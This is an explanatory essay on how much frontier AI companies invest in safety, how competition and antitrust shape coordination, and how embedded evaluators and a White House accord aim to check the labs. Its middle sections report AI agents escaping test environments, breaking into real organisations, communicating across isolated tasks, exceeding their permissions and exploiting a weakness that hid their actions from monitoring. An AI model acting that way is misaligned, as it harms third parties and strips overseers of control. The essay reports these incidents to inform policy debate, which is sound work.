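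Economists can only model how much safety research society would choose. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) describes a regulator who moves some of a laboratory's computing power into safety research. The regulator can take it from customers, who then get less service, or from research that makes models more capable. In Gan's model, taking computing power from customers and using it early cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the danger is lower to begin with. Of the rules Gan tested, those that also cut capability research lowered the chance by at most one more percentage point. These results depend on Gan's assumptions about the danger and about how well safety research works. They suggest that a large shift could be worthwhile, but they don't show that present spending is too low.

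### How much do companies spend?

Anthropic has published the most specific figure. About 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July 2026 went to safety work, according to The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI*. Anthropic calls this conservative because it counted work as capability work if it advanced safety and capability equally. But Anthropic classified its own work, and one week may not be typical.

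News reports disagree about what another of Anthropic's figures, 12%, measures. The Indian Express describes it as the share of AI-conducted research that concerned safety. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, writes that 6–12% of computing went to "safety monitoring", depending on the type of research. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) describes the 12% as the share of research computing used by all AI-driven work, not only safety work. The 6% is therefore the more reliable figure to use.

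Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.9 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. If 6% of that went to safety, the amount was about $360 million, which is large for a research field but only 2% of Anthropic's revenue. This figure applies a share from one week in July to spending up to June, and it leaves out salaries.

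Companies say even less about their safety staff. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that wants to reduce the risks of powerful technologies, asked companies how many technical staff worked mainly on safety research. Five companies returned the survey, but only Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave a number. It reported "10+" staff and described their work as protecting current products, for example by stopping users from getting around safeguards. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named their teams but did not say how many people were on them.

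OpenAI also told the Institute that its non-profit foundation had committed $25 billion to health and to making society more resilient to AI, with at least $1 billion of it due within a year of March 2026. This could become one of the largest sources of money for safety research outside the companies. However, the total also covers medical research and does not show how much OpenAI spends on making its own models safe.

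In September 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the chance that AI would go "really, really badly" at 25%. Doubling Anthropic's safety computing would cost about $700 million a year at the rate of early 2026. If a disaster would cost the world $10 trillion, less than a tenth of a year's output, the extra work would be worth the money if it cut the probability by roughly 0.007 percentage points, or about one part in 3,500 of a 25% risk.

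By this measure, Anthropic spends too little on safety unless more computing power for safety work would achieve almost nothing. It might achieve that little if the company lacks the researchers or ideas to use it, or if most of the danger comes from other developers. The cost would also be higher than $700 million if the company had to take scarce chips away from profitable work. But the threshold is so low that these objections would have to be very strong to change the conclusion.

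### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems smarter than themselves. It promised this work a fifth of the computing power it had obtained by then, to be used over four years. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team who said it never received anything close to that. Managers repeatedly refused its requests for chips, including spare capacity between the quarterly budgets. OpenAI dissolved the team of about 25 people in May 2024, after both its leaders, Sutskever and Jan Leike, had resigned. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

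The New Yorker later put the team's share at around 1–2% of OpenAI's computing power, on the oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew. The pledge was vague enough to permit such a small share for a while. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it would get equal amounts each year or most of the total in the fourth year. The 20% referred only to computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Spread evenly over four years, this would be 5% of the 2023 amount each year. If OpenAI's computing power then tripled, the same quantity would be less than 2% of the new total.

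The refused requests are better evidence that OpenAI did not honour the pledge, because the team had work it wanted to do and its budget was far below the promised amount. OpenAI later said the commitment had always covered safety work across the company and that it was still keeping it. The first claim is hard to reconcile with the 2023 announcement, which presented the 20% together with the new team. The pledge's four years end in July 2027, when OpenAI could settle the matter by publishing how much computing its safety work had used.

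Competition probably contributed, since OpenAI's products needed the same chips, but office politics also seem to have mattered. Most of Kahn's sources said the team's shortage of computing power got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to remove Altman as chief executive and then lost his influence. Another source said the team had been short of computing power from the start. Altman and Brockman also argued for emphasizing tests of models under development much more than theories about future ones. A company without rivals could reach the same view, though it also suits a company in a hurry to release models.

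### Shorter tests and looser frameworks

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside testers only days to examine its newest models. Testers had been given six months to test GPT-4, and one said they had found some dangerous abilities only after two months. People familiar with the process blamed pressure to release models quickly. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it. Both explanations could be true, since automated tests quickly check for known dangers but are a poor substitute for people who spend weeks looking for unknown ones.

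Most leading companies also have a safety framework, a document that lists the dangerous abilities they test for and the protections they require. OpenAI's April 2025 version allows the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to announce any such change and to remain more protective than the other developer. The clause has no effect unless OpenAI uses it, but it could allow one careless developer to lower another's standards.

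Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped a commitment to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Anthropic would now consider a pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, told TIME that stopping would not help anyone while competitors were pressing ahead. Anthropic also said that its tests were less conclusive than it had expected, which made it hard to tell when a model had reached one of the policy's thresholds.

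This is the clearest case in which a company gave competition as its reason for weakening a safety commitment. Kaplan's argument has some merit, because a pause by the most careful company could leave a less careful one in the lead. But the original commitment was valuable because it applied when stopping would hurt the company. A pause hurts Anthropic relatively little if it has a significant lead.

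The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. It gave Anthropic the highest overall grade, a C+, and failed Elon Musk's xAI, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral. No company got more than a D+ for its plans to control AI that could threaten humanity's survival.

These grades are informed opinions about what companies disclose, not measurements of what they invest. Seven reviewers decided for themselves how to weigh the evidence, and the Institute could not verify what the companies told it. A secretive company may score badly even if it does good safety work, and a company may publish an impressive framework and then fail to follow it. The evidence only runs to 3 June 2026, so the grades do not reflect the incidents that followed.

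The reviewers identified a weakness that soon became important. OpenAI had told the Institute that many of its staff had started using the model before outside safety testing ended. Models can therefore cause harm inside a company, or escape from it, before anyone outside has examined them. Anthropic had a similar gap, according to a critic quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. The company had written a second, weaker framework with no binding rules on how it used models internally.

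### Agents break into real systems

In July 2026 OpenAI tested the hacking skills of a large group of AI agents in what it thought was an isolated environment. The agents escaped and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and of four other services, according to Fortune (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack. It found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 took part in the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked.

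Anthropic reviewed its own tests and disclosed at the end of July that three of its models had broken into three real organisations since April. It told Congress that the break-ins resulted from mistakes in setting up the tests and were not evidence that the models had the wrong goals. It later retreated from that position.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI had another escape in September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

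Organisations without rivals also make configuration errors, so the break-ins don't prove that competition made the companies careless. The evidence would be stronger if records showed that managers knew the isolation was weak and postponed repairs to save time, but the accounts above describe mistakes, not such a decision. The models' abilities may also have outgrown precautions that were adequate a year earlier.

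OpenAI's later findings are stronger evidence that it had invested too little. It had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and they found flaws that nobody at the company had known about. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes agents escaping from virtual machines (simulated computers meant to contain a program), finding new routes to the internet, and communicating between tasks that should have been separate. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, less than two weeks after the September incident, and it could have run a search of that length before July.

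OpenAI's earlier models might not have been skilled enough to find these flaws. But in a pilot review earlier in 2026, the non-profits METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, though METR and Redwood had not checked the fixes when they published their findings in October. A small outside team could evidently find important faults, so more work of this kind would probably have been worth its cost.

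### Pauses and withheld models

OpenAI did accept substantial disruption to its work after these incidents. It immediately stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet-connected tools on its research computers, and then reviewed each job before letting it restart. It also paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the company said it had slowed down to give itself time to meet its new standards.

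OpenAI wrote that the stricter security had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the company gave safety and alignment work priority when it moved projects to more secure computers. OpenAI also began to rewrite its safety framework because its models were approaching or reaching the old one's critical thresholds. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company planned to introduce safeguards earlier in development and monitor models more closely throughout.

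After the September escape, OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its permissions in internal tests. Shelving a finished model probably costs a company more than a short pause in training.

Anthropic halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities, paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, and moved about 150 engineers to safety and security work. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that the company had also delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns. Anthropic disclosed the delay in its IPO filing in October.

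These decisions show that companies can slow down even under strong competition. But the companies also had selfish reasons to do so, since another escape so soon after the first would have done them much more harm. OpenAI and Anthropic would probably have needed better security anyway, because a model that can break out of a test can also damage its developer's own systems.

Most of this restraint followed an incident. The main exception is Anthropic's decision not to generally release Mythos, a model that found thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software. The public got a successor with more safeguards in June 2026. The company had also held back its first version of Claude in 2022. Amodei counts the Mythos delay among several costly choices Anthropic made for safety, along with strict filtering of biological questions and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. The blogger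 thezvi agrees that these choices were costly but thinks other considerations forced some of them.

The timing could mean either that companies neglected security until a failure embarrassed them or that they learned something they could not reasonably have known before. The second explanation fits the July attack better than the September one, because by September OpenAI had spent weeks tightening its security. Either way, companies that improve mainly after incidents will be poorly prepared for a danger whose first incident is a catastrophe.

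### Would safety get a larger share without rivals?

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic published its research figures and said it would expect them to shift if developers coordinated on a slower pace. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company's share-offering documents say that it will slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort, and that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't succeed in using AI to build better AI. Anthropic has an interest in blaming its rivals, but investors could sue over a misleading claim in the share-offering documents, which makes them more credible than an ordinary press release.

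METR found in November 2026 that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). While METR was carrying out its review, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. His company's behaviour is consistent with a belief that it would be useless to slow down alone, but also with simply wanting to win.

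AI can speed up safety work as well as capability research, so faster research doesn't necessarily mean that safety is falling behind. OpenAI lists automating alignment research among its safety projects and expects models to do most security work soon, including defence against other models. If AI doubled the output of both safety and capability researchers, safety's share of the total work would stay the same, though people would have less time to react to each new model. If AI helped capability research more, perhaps because a computer can score a model's programming more easily than its honesty, a company would have to put a larger share of its resources into safety to keep up.

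Outsiders can't yet tell which is happening. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the details would give others a "roadmap" for going faster and so increase the danger. This concern is reasonable for research methods, but it applies much less to a company's total safety spending or the size of its safety staff, because a rival would learn very little from those figures about how to build a better model.

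## Can competing developers coordinate?

Anthropic has told investors that it will slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort. Whether such an effort could last depends on what a company gains by racing while its rivals hold back. Imagine two developers who each choose between care and speed. One of them gets these payoffs, and the other's are the same with the roles reversed:

| | Rival is careful | Rival races |
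|---|---|---|
| Being careful pays | 4 | 0 |
| Racing pays | 5 or 3 | 2 |

If racing alone gives a developer 5, racing is always the better choice, because the developer gets 5 instead of 4 against a careful rival and 2 instead of 0 against a rival that races. Both developers therefore race and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 4 they would each get if both were careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

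The payoff from racing alone might be only 3, perhaps because a rushed system could cause a disaster that also hurts the winner. The best choice then depends on how likely the rival is to be careful. If that probability is p, the average payoff is 4p from being careful and 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, from racing, so being careful is better when p is above two-thirds. This is an assurance game, in which each developer wants to be careful if it can trust the other to be careful too.

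In an assurance game, even weak checks can be enough to make a developer choose care over racing. A developer that thinks its rival is 60% likely to be careful will race. But if an inspector who catches racers half the time finds nothing wrong with the rival, that probability rises to 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5), or 75%, and care becomes the better choice.

In a prisoner's dilemma, a developer would only learn from the same inspection that it can race and collect 5. Somebody also has to penalize racing. A fine of 1.5 would cut the payoff from racing alone to 3.5 and the payoff when both race to 0.5, which turns the dilemma into an assurance game. A fine above 2 would make care the better choice whatever the rival did. Rivals who deal with each other for years can also punish one another. A developer that breaks an agreement gains 1 a year until the others notice and start racing too, then loses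 2 a year. The threat of that loss won't deter a developer if the first company to build a very powerful system wins permanently.

Public statements don't show whether an AI company would keep its word once the others had slowed down, since it would prefer a joint slowdown to a joint race either way. *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express describes a model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute in which a greater advantage for the winner means an agreement is rational in fewer situations. If President Trump is right that "whoever wins AI, wins," an agreement would be rational in very few.

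### Who pays, and is it legal?

Someone has to write common standards, build monitoring tools and pay inspectors. If a shared safety test costs 6 to develop and is worth 2 to each of five developers, its total value is 10, but no developer will spend 6 to get 2, and each has a reason to wait for another to pay.

In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic announced that it and the consulting firm Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in the capacity to evaluate frontier AI. But a company that pays its own evaluator has influence over the result. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

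Competition law is a further obstacle. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements between rivals that unreasonably restrain trade. According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, a court could treat a joint slowdown as an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation, and existing protections for research partnerships cover such a pact only partly.

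AI companies have disagreed about how much antitrust permission they need to coordinate. Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said his company had already worked with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and didn't need a waiver to talk about it. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that by October AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together.

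American antitrust officials are mostly sceptical of an exemption but willing to allow some cooperation. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* collects their statements. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect the leading companies from challengers. Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested existing law has enough room for safety cooperation and offered to meet any laboratory with a concern. His predecessor Jonathan Kanter also thinks genuine safety work needs no exemption.

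Woodward alluded to a 2014 statement in which the FTC and the Justice Department said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyberattacks was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. AI companies could probably share dangerous test results or methods of attack on the same basis. But the statement doesn't settle whether rivals may agree on how fast to develop models or when to release them, as a joint slowdown would require. The Justice Department is reportedly considering new guidance. Companies can also ask the department whether it would object to a planned collaboration.

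The department's approval wouldn't necessarily protect them from private lawsuits. One such suit, filed on 18 September, accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI of agreeing to slow development, according to *The Buist lawsuit credibly argues that AI-safety coordination could become an antitrust problem* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), an analysis written by ChatGPT. The analysis concludes that the public evidence suggests coordination but doesn't prove an unlawful cartel. A law that limited every company's pace would avoid much of this difficulty, because the companies wouldn't need to make an agreement with each other. It could also bind companies that don't want to cooperate.

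### Sharing tests and asking for tools

Developers first cooperated by sharing information that helps everyone and gives away little. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying abilities in their models. Officials already accept similar sharing in cybersecurity. The Forum can spread good practice, but it cannot make a member delay a model.

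In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published tests of each other's models, which PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models* summarises. Anthropic found OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini at least as well aligned as its own models, but saw worrying behaviour in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially in how readily they helped with misuse. OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude 4 models were good at putting the developer's instructions before the user's but weaker at resisting attempts to get around their safeguards.

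The exchange showed that direct competitors can find and publish faults in each other's products, but it covered only models already on sale. About 95% of the agents that escaped during OpenAI's hacking test in July 2026 ran on an unreleased research model, according to Holland & Knight. A test of public models would not have included that model.

*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes a more ambitious scheme, in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous abilities would stop some of its work and notify the others, who would stop related work too. They would resume only after meeting agreed safety thresholds. This would make each company's restraint depend on the others', which is what developers need in an assurance game.

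In July 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which had 1,224 signatures according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They argued that competition puts each company and country under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for slowing automated AI development, but didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* replies that it may be better to start with American regulation than with an international agreement.

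### Inspectors inside the companies

In September, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Companies would give outside evaluators "employee-like access", companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and their governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian governments. He compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it.

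The companies then had to decide what the evaluators could publish. As late as 5 October, both wanted strict editorial control, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. They feared evaluators would reveal trade secrets or take them to a rival. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports.

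On 15 October Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and access to internal systems. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that this access is broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. METR can publish without prior approval, but Anthropic may redact customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model design. Anthropic reserves the right to approve reports from newer evaluators.

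OpenAI's programme, announced on 16 November, is narrower:

| Evaluator | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether it would notice | Four months |
| Goodfire | Analysing the inner workings of models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run, with a second study not yet settled |
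| Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, no public results on internal models |

thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but argues that it breaks Altman's promise. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. None of the evaluators can read the company's internal messages, according to a researcher quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

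Rivals need to know whether a company is keeping its commitments, but according to thezvi, none of OpenAI's four projects checks this. The projects could still find dangerous behaviour, though finding none would be limited evidence of safety. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to draw conclusions beyond the particular situations tested.

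Checking a developer's conduct may be easier than checking whether its model is safe. An inspector with access to computing records can see whether a company is training a model it promised to postpone, without predicting how the model will behave. It may be safer for the inspector to tell rivals that a company has kept its promises than to reveal how far ahead it is, because in Armstrong and colleagues' race model, hostile teams can take more risks once they know one another's capabilities.

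By November, Amodei (2026) was asking for laws as well as promises. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* calls for compulsory risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and for limits on how fast AI systems can build their successors. Such rules would provide the penalties that voluntary evaluation lacks.

### The White House accord

The American government preferred a voluntary approach. On 29 September Trump signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI. According to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), it commits each company to four controls. The company monitors its models for dangerous behaviour, an internal team checks the monitoring, an outside auditor checks both, and an independent committee of the board reviews the audits and makes sure the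 company fixes any faults.

The accord has no formal means of enforcement. Trump called it "morally binding". It also doesn't limit the pace of development, so a company could meet every term and still race.

On 3 December, the White House and the companies set deadlines for the accord. By the end of 2026, each company is to have an internal team and an external auditor, and to announce how it will monitor its models. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 and will "aim" to have the board committees meet by then. Outsiders can use these dates to see which companies are late, and this puts some pressure on those that care about their reputation.

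Existing law may provide stronger penalties. The FTC is investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices. A new federal task force is considering how liability law applies to AI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says the task force must report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of its creation in October. In November, California sued OpenAI over what the state's attorney general called 80 incidents of "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If such cases succeed, they will make racing more expensive, as the fine does in the prisoner's dilemma.

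### The United States and China

Four days before the accord, the United States announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China and a channel for warning each other about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes statements from both governments. They agreed to exchange views on risks and benefits, and the next exchange is due in November. Neither statement mentions inspections or limits on development.

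Before travelling to China for Trump's third meeting of the year with Xi Jinping, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would advance the dialogue in Shenzhen. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* lists the dialogue's aims as avoiding misunderstandings, sharing good methods of testing models, keeping human judgement in control and setting up the warning channel. A warning channel is useful even between governments that intend to race, because neither wants to mistake an AI accident for an attack, but it would do little to persuade either that the other had slowed down.

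The New Indian Express compares this problem with the test ban treaty of 1963, which prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere but not underground, because other countries could detect only atmospheric tests from a distance. From outside, a data centre used to train a more powerful model looks just like one used to answer questions. Inspectors could check inside, but neither country seems likely to admit the other's inspectors while each sees AI as a source of military power.

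### Why sceptics oppose a joint slowdown

The companies asking for coordination also have the most to protect. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure can cause a race to the bottom, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself when Anthropic is winning. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, opposes rules written by a few companies "behind an antitrust waiver". The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that only rich, established companies could afford heavy regulation. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse, but propose a way to hold safety talks without one.

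Whether an agreement protects the leaders depends largely on whom it covers. If every developer had to spend $20 million a year on audits, Anthropic would barely be affected, but a year of audits would take 40% of the $50 million that Inception, the start-up working on diffusion models, raised in 2025. Rules that apply only to the most capable models would spare such companies. Even so, if all the leaders slowed down equally, the second would find it harder to overtake the first.

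Foreign rivals are a more serious difficulty. If a developer outside the agreement kept racing, the payoff to two careful companies might fall from 4 to 2.5. If the other payoffs stayed the same, racing alone would still yield 3, so the assurance game would become a prisoner's dilemma. The size of the lead therefore matters. If American companies were a year ahead and slowed to half speed, a rival that continued at full speed would catch up in two years, or longer if it depended on copying their methods. Amodei wants to preserve the lead with export controls on chips, but this makes an agreement with China harder. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, by the technology writer Alberto, quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times as calling the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development.

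An agreement could also make today's technical approach harder to leave. Suppose a standard required models to explain their reasoning in words so that inspectors could read it. Many language models could comply, but a world model that plans with abstract summaries might not, even if it were safer. Auditors would learn their work on language models, and new designs would also have to fit their tests, much as typing schools helped keep QWERTY in place. Rules that specified the harm to avoid and accepted any convincing evidence of safety would reduce this danger, but they would be harder to enforce because inspectors would need a different way to check each new design.
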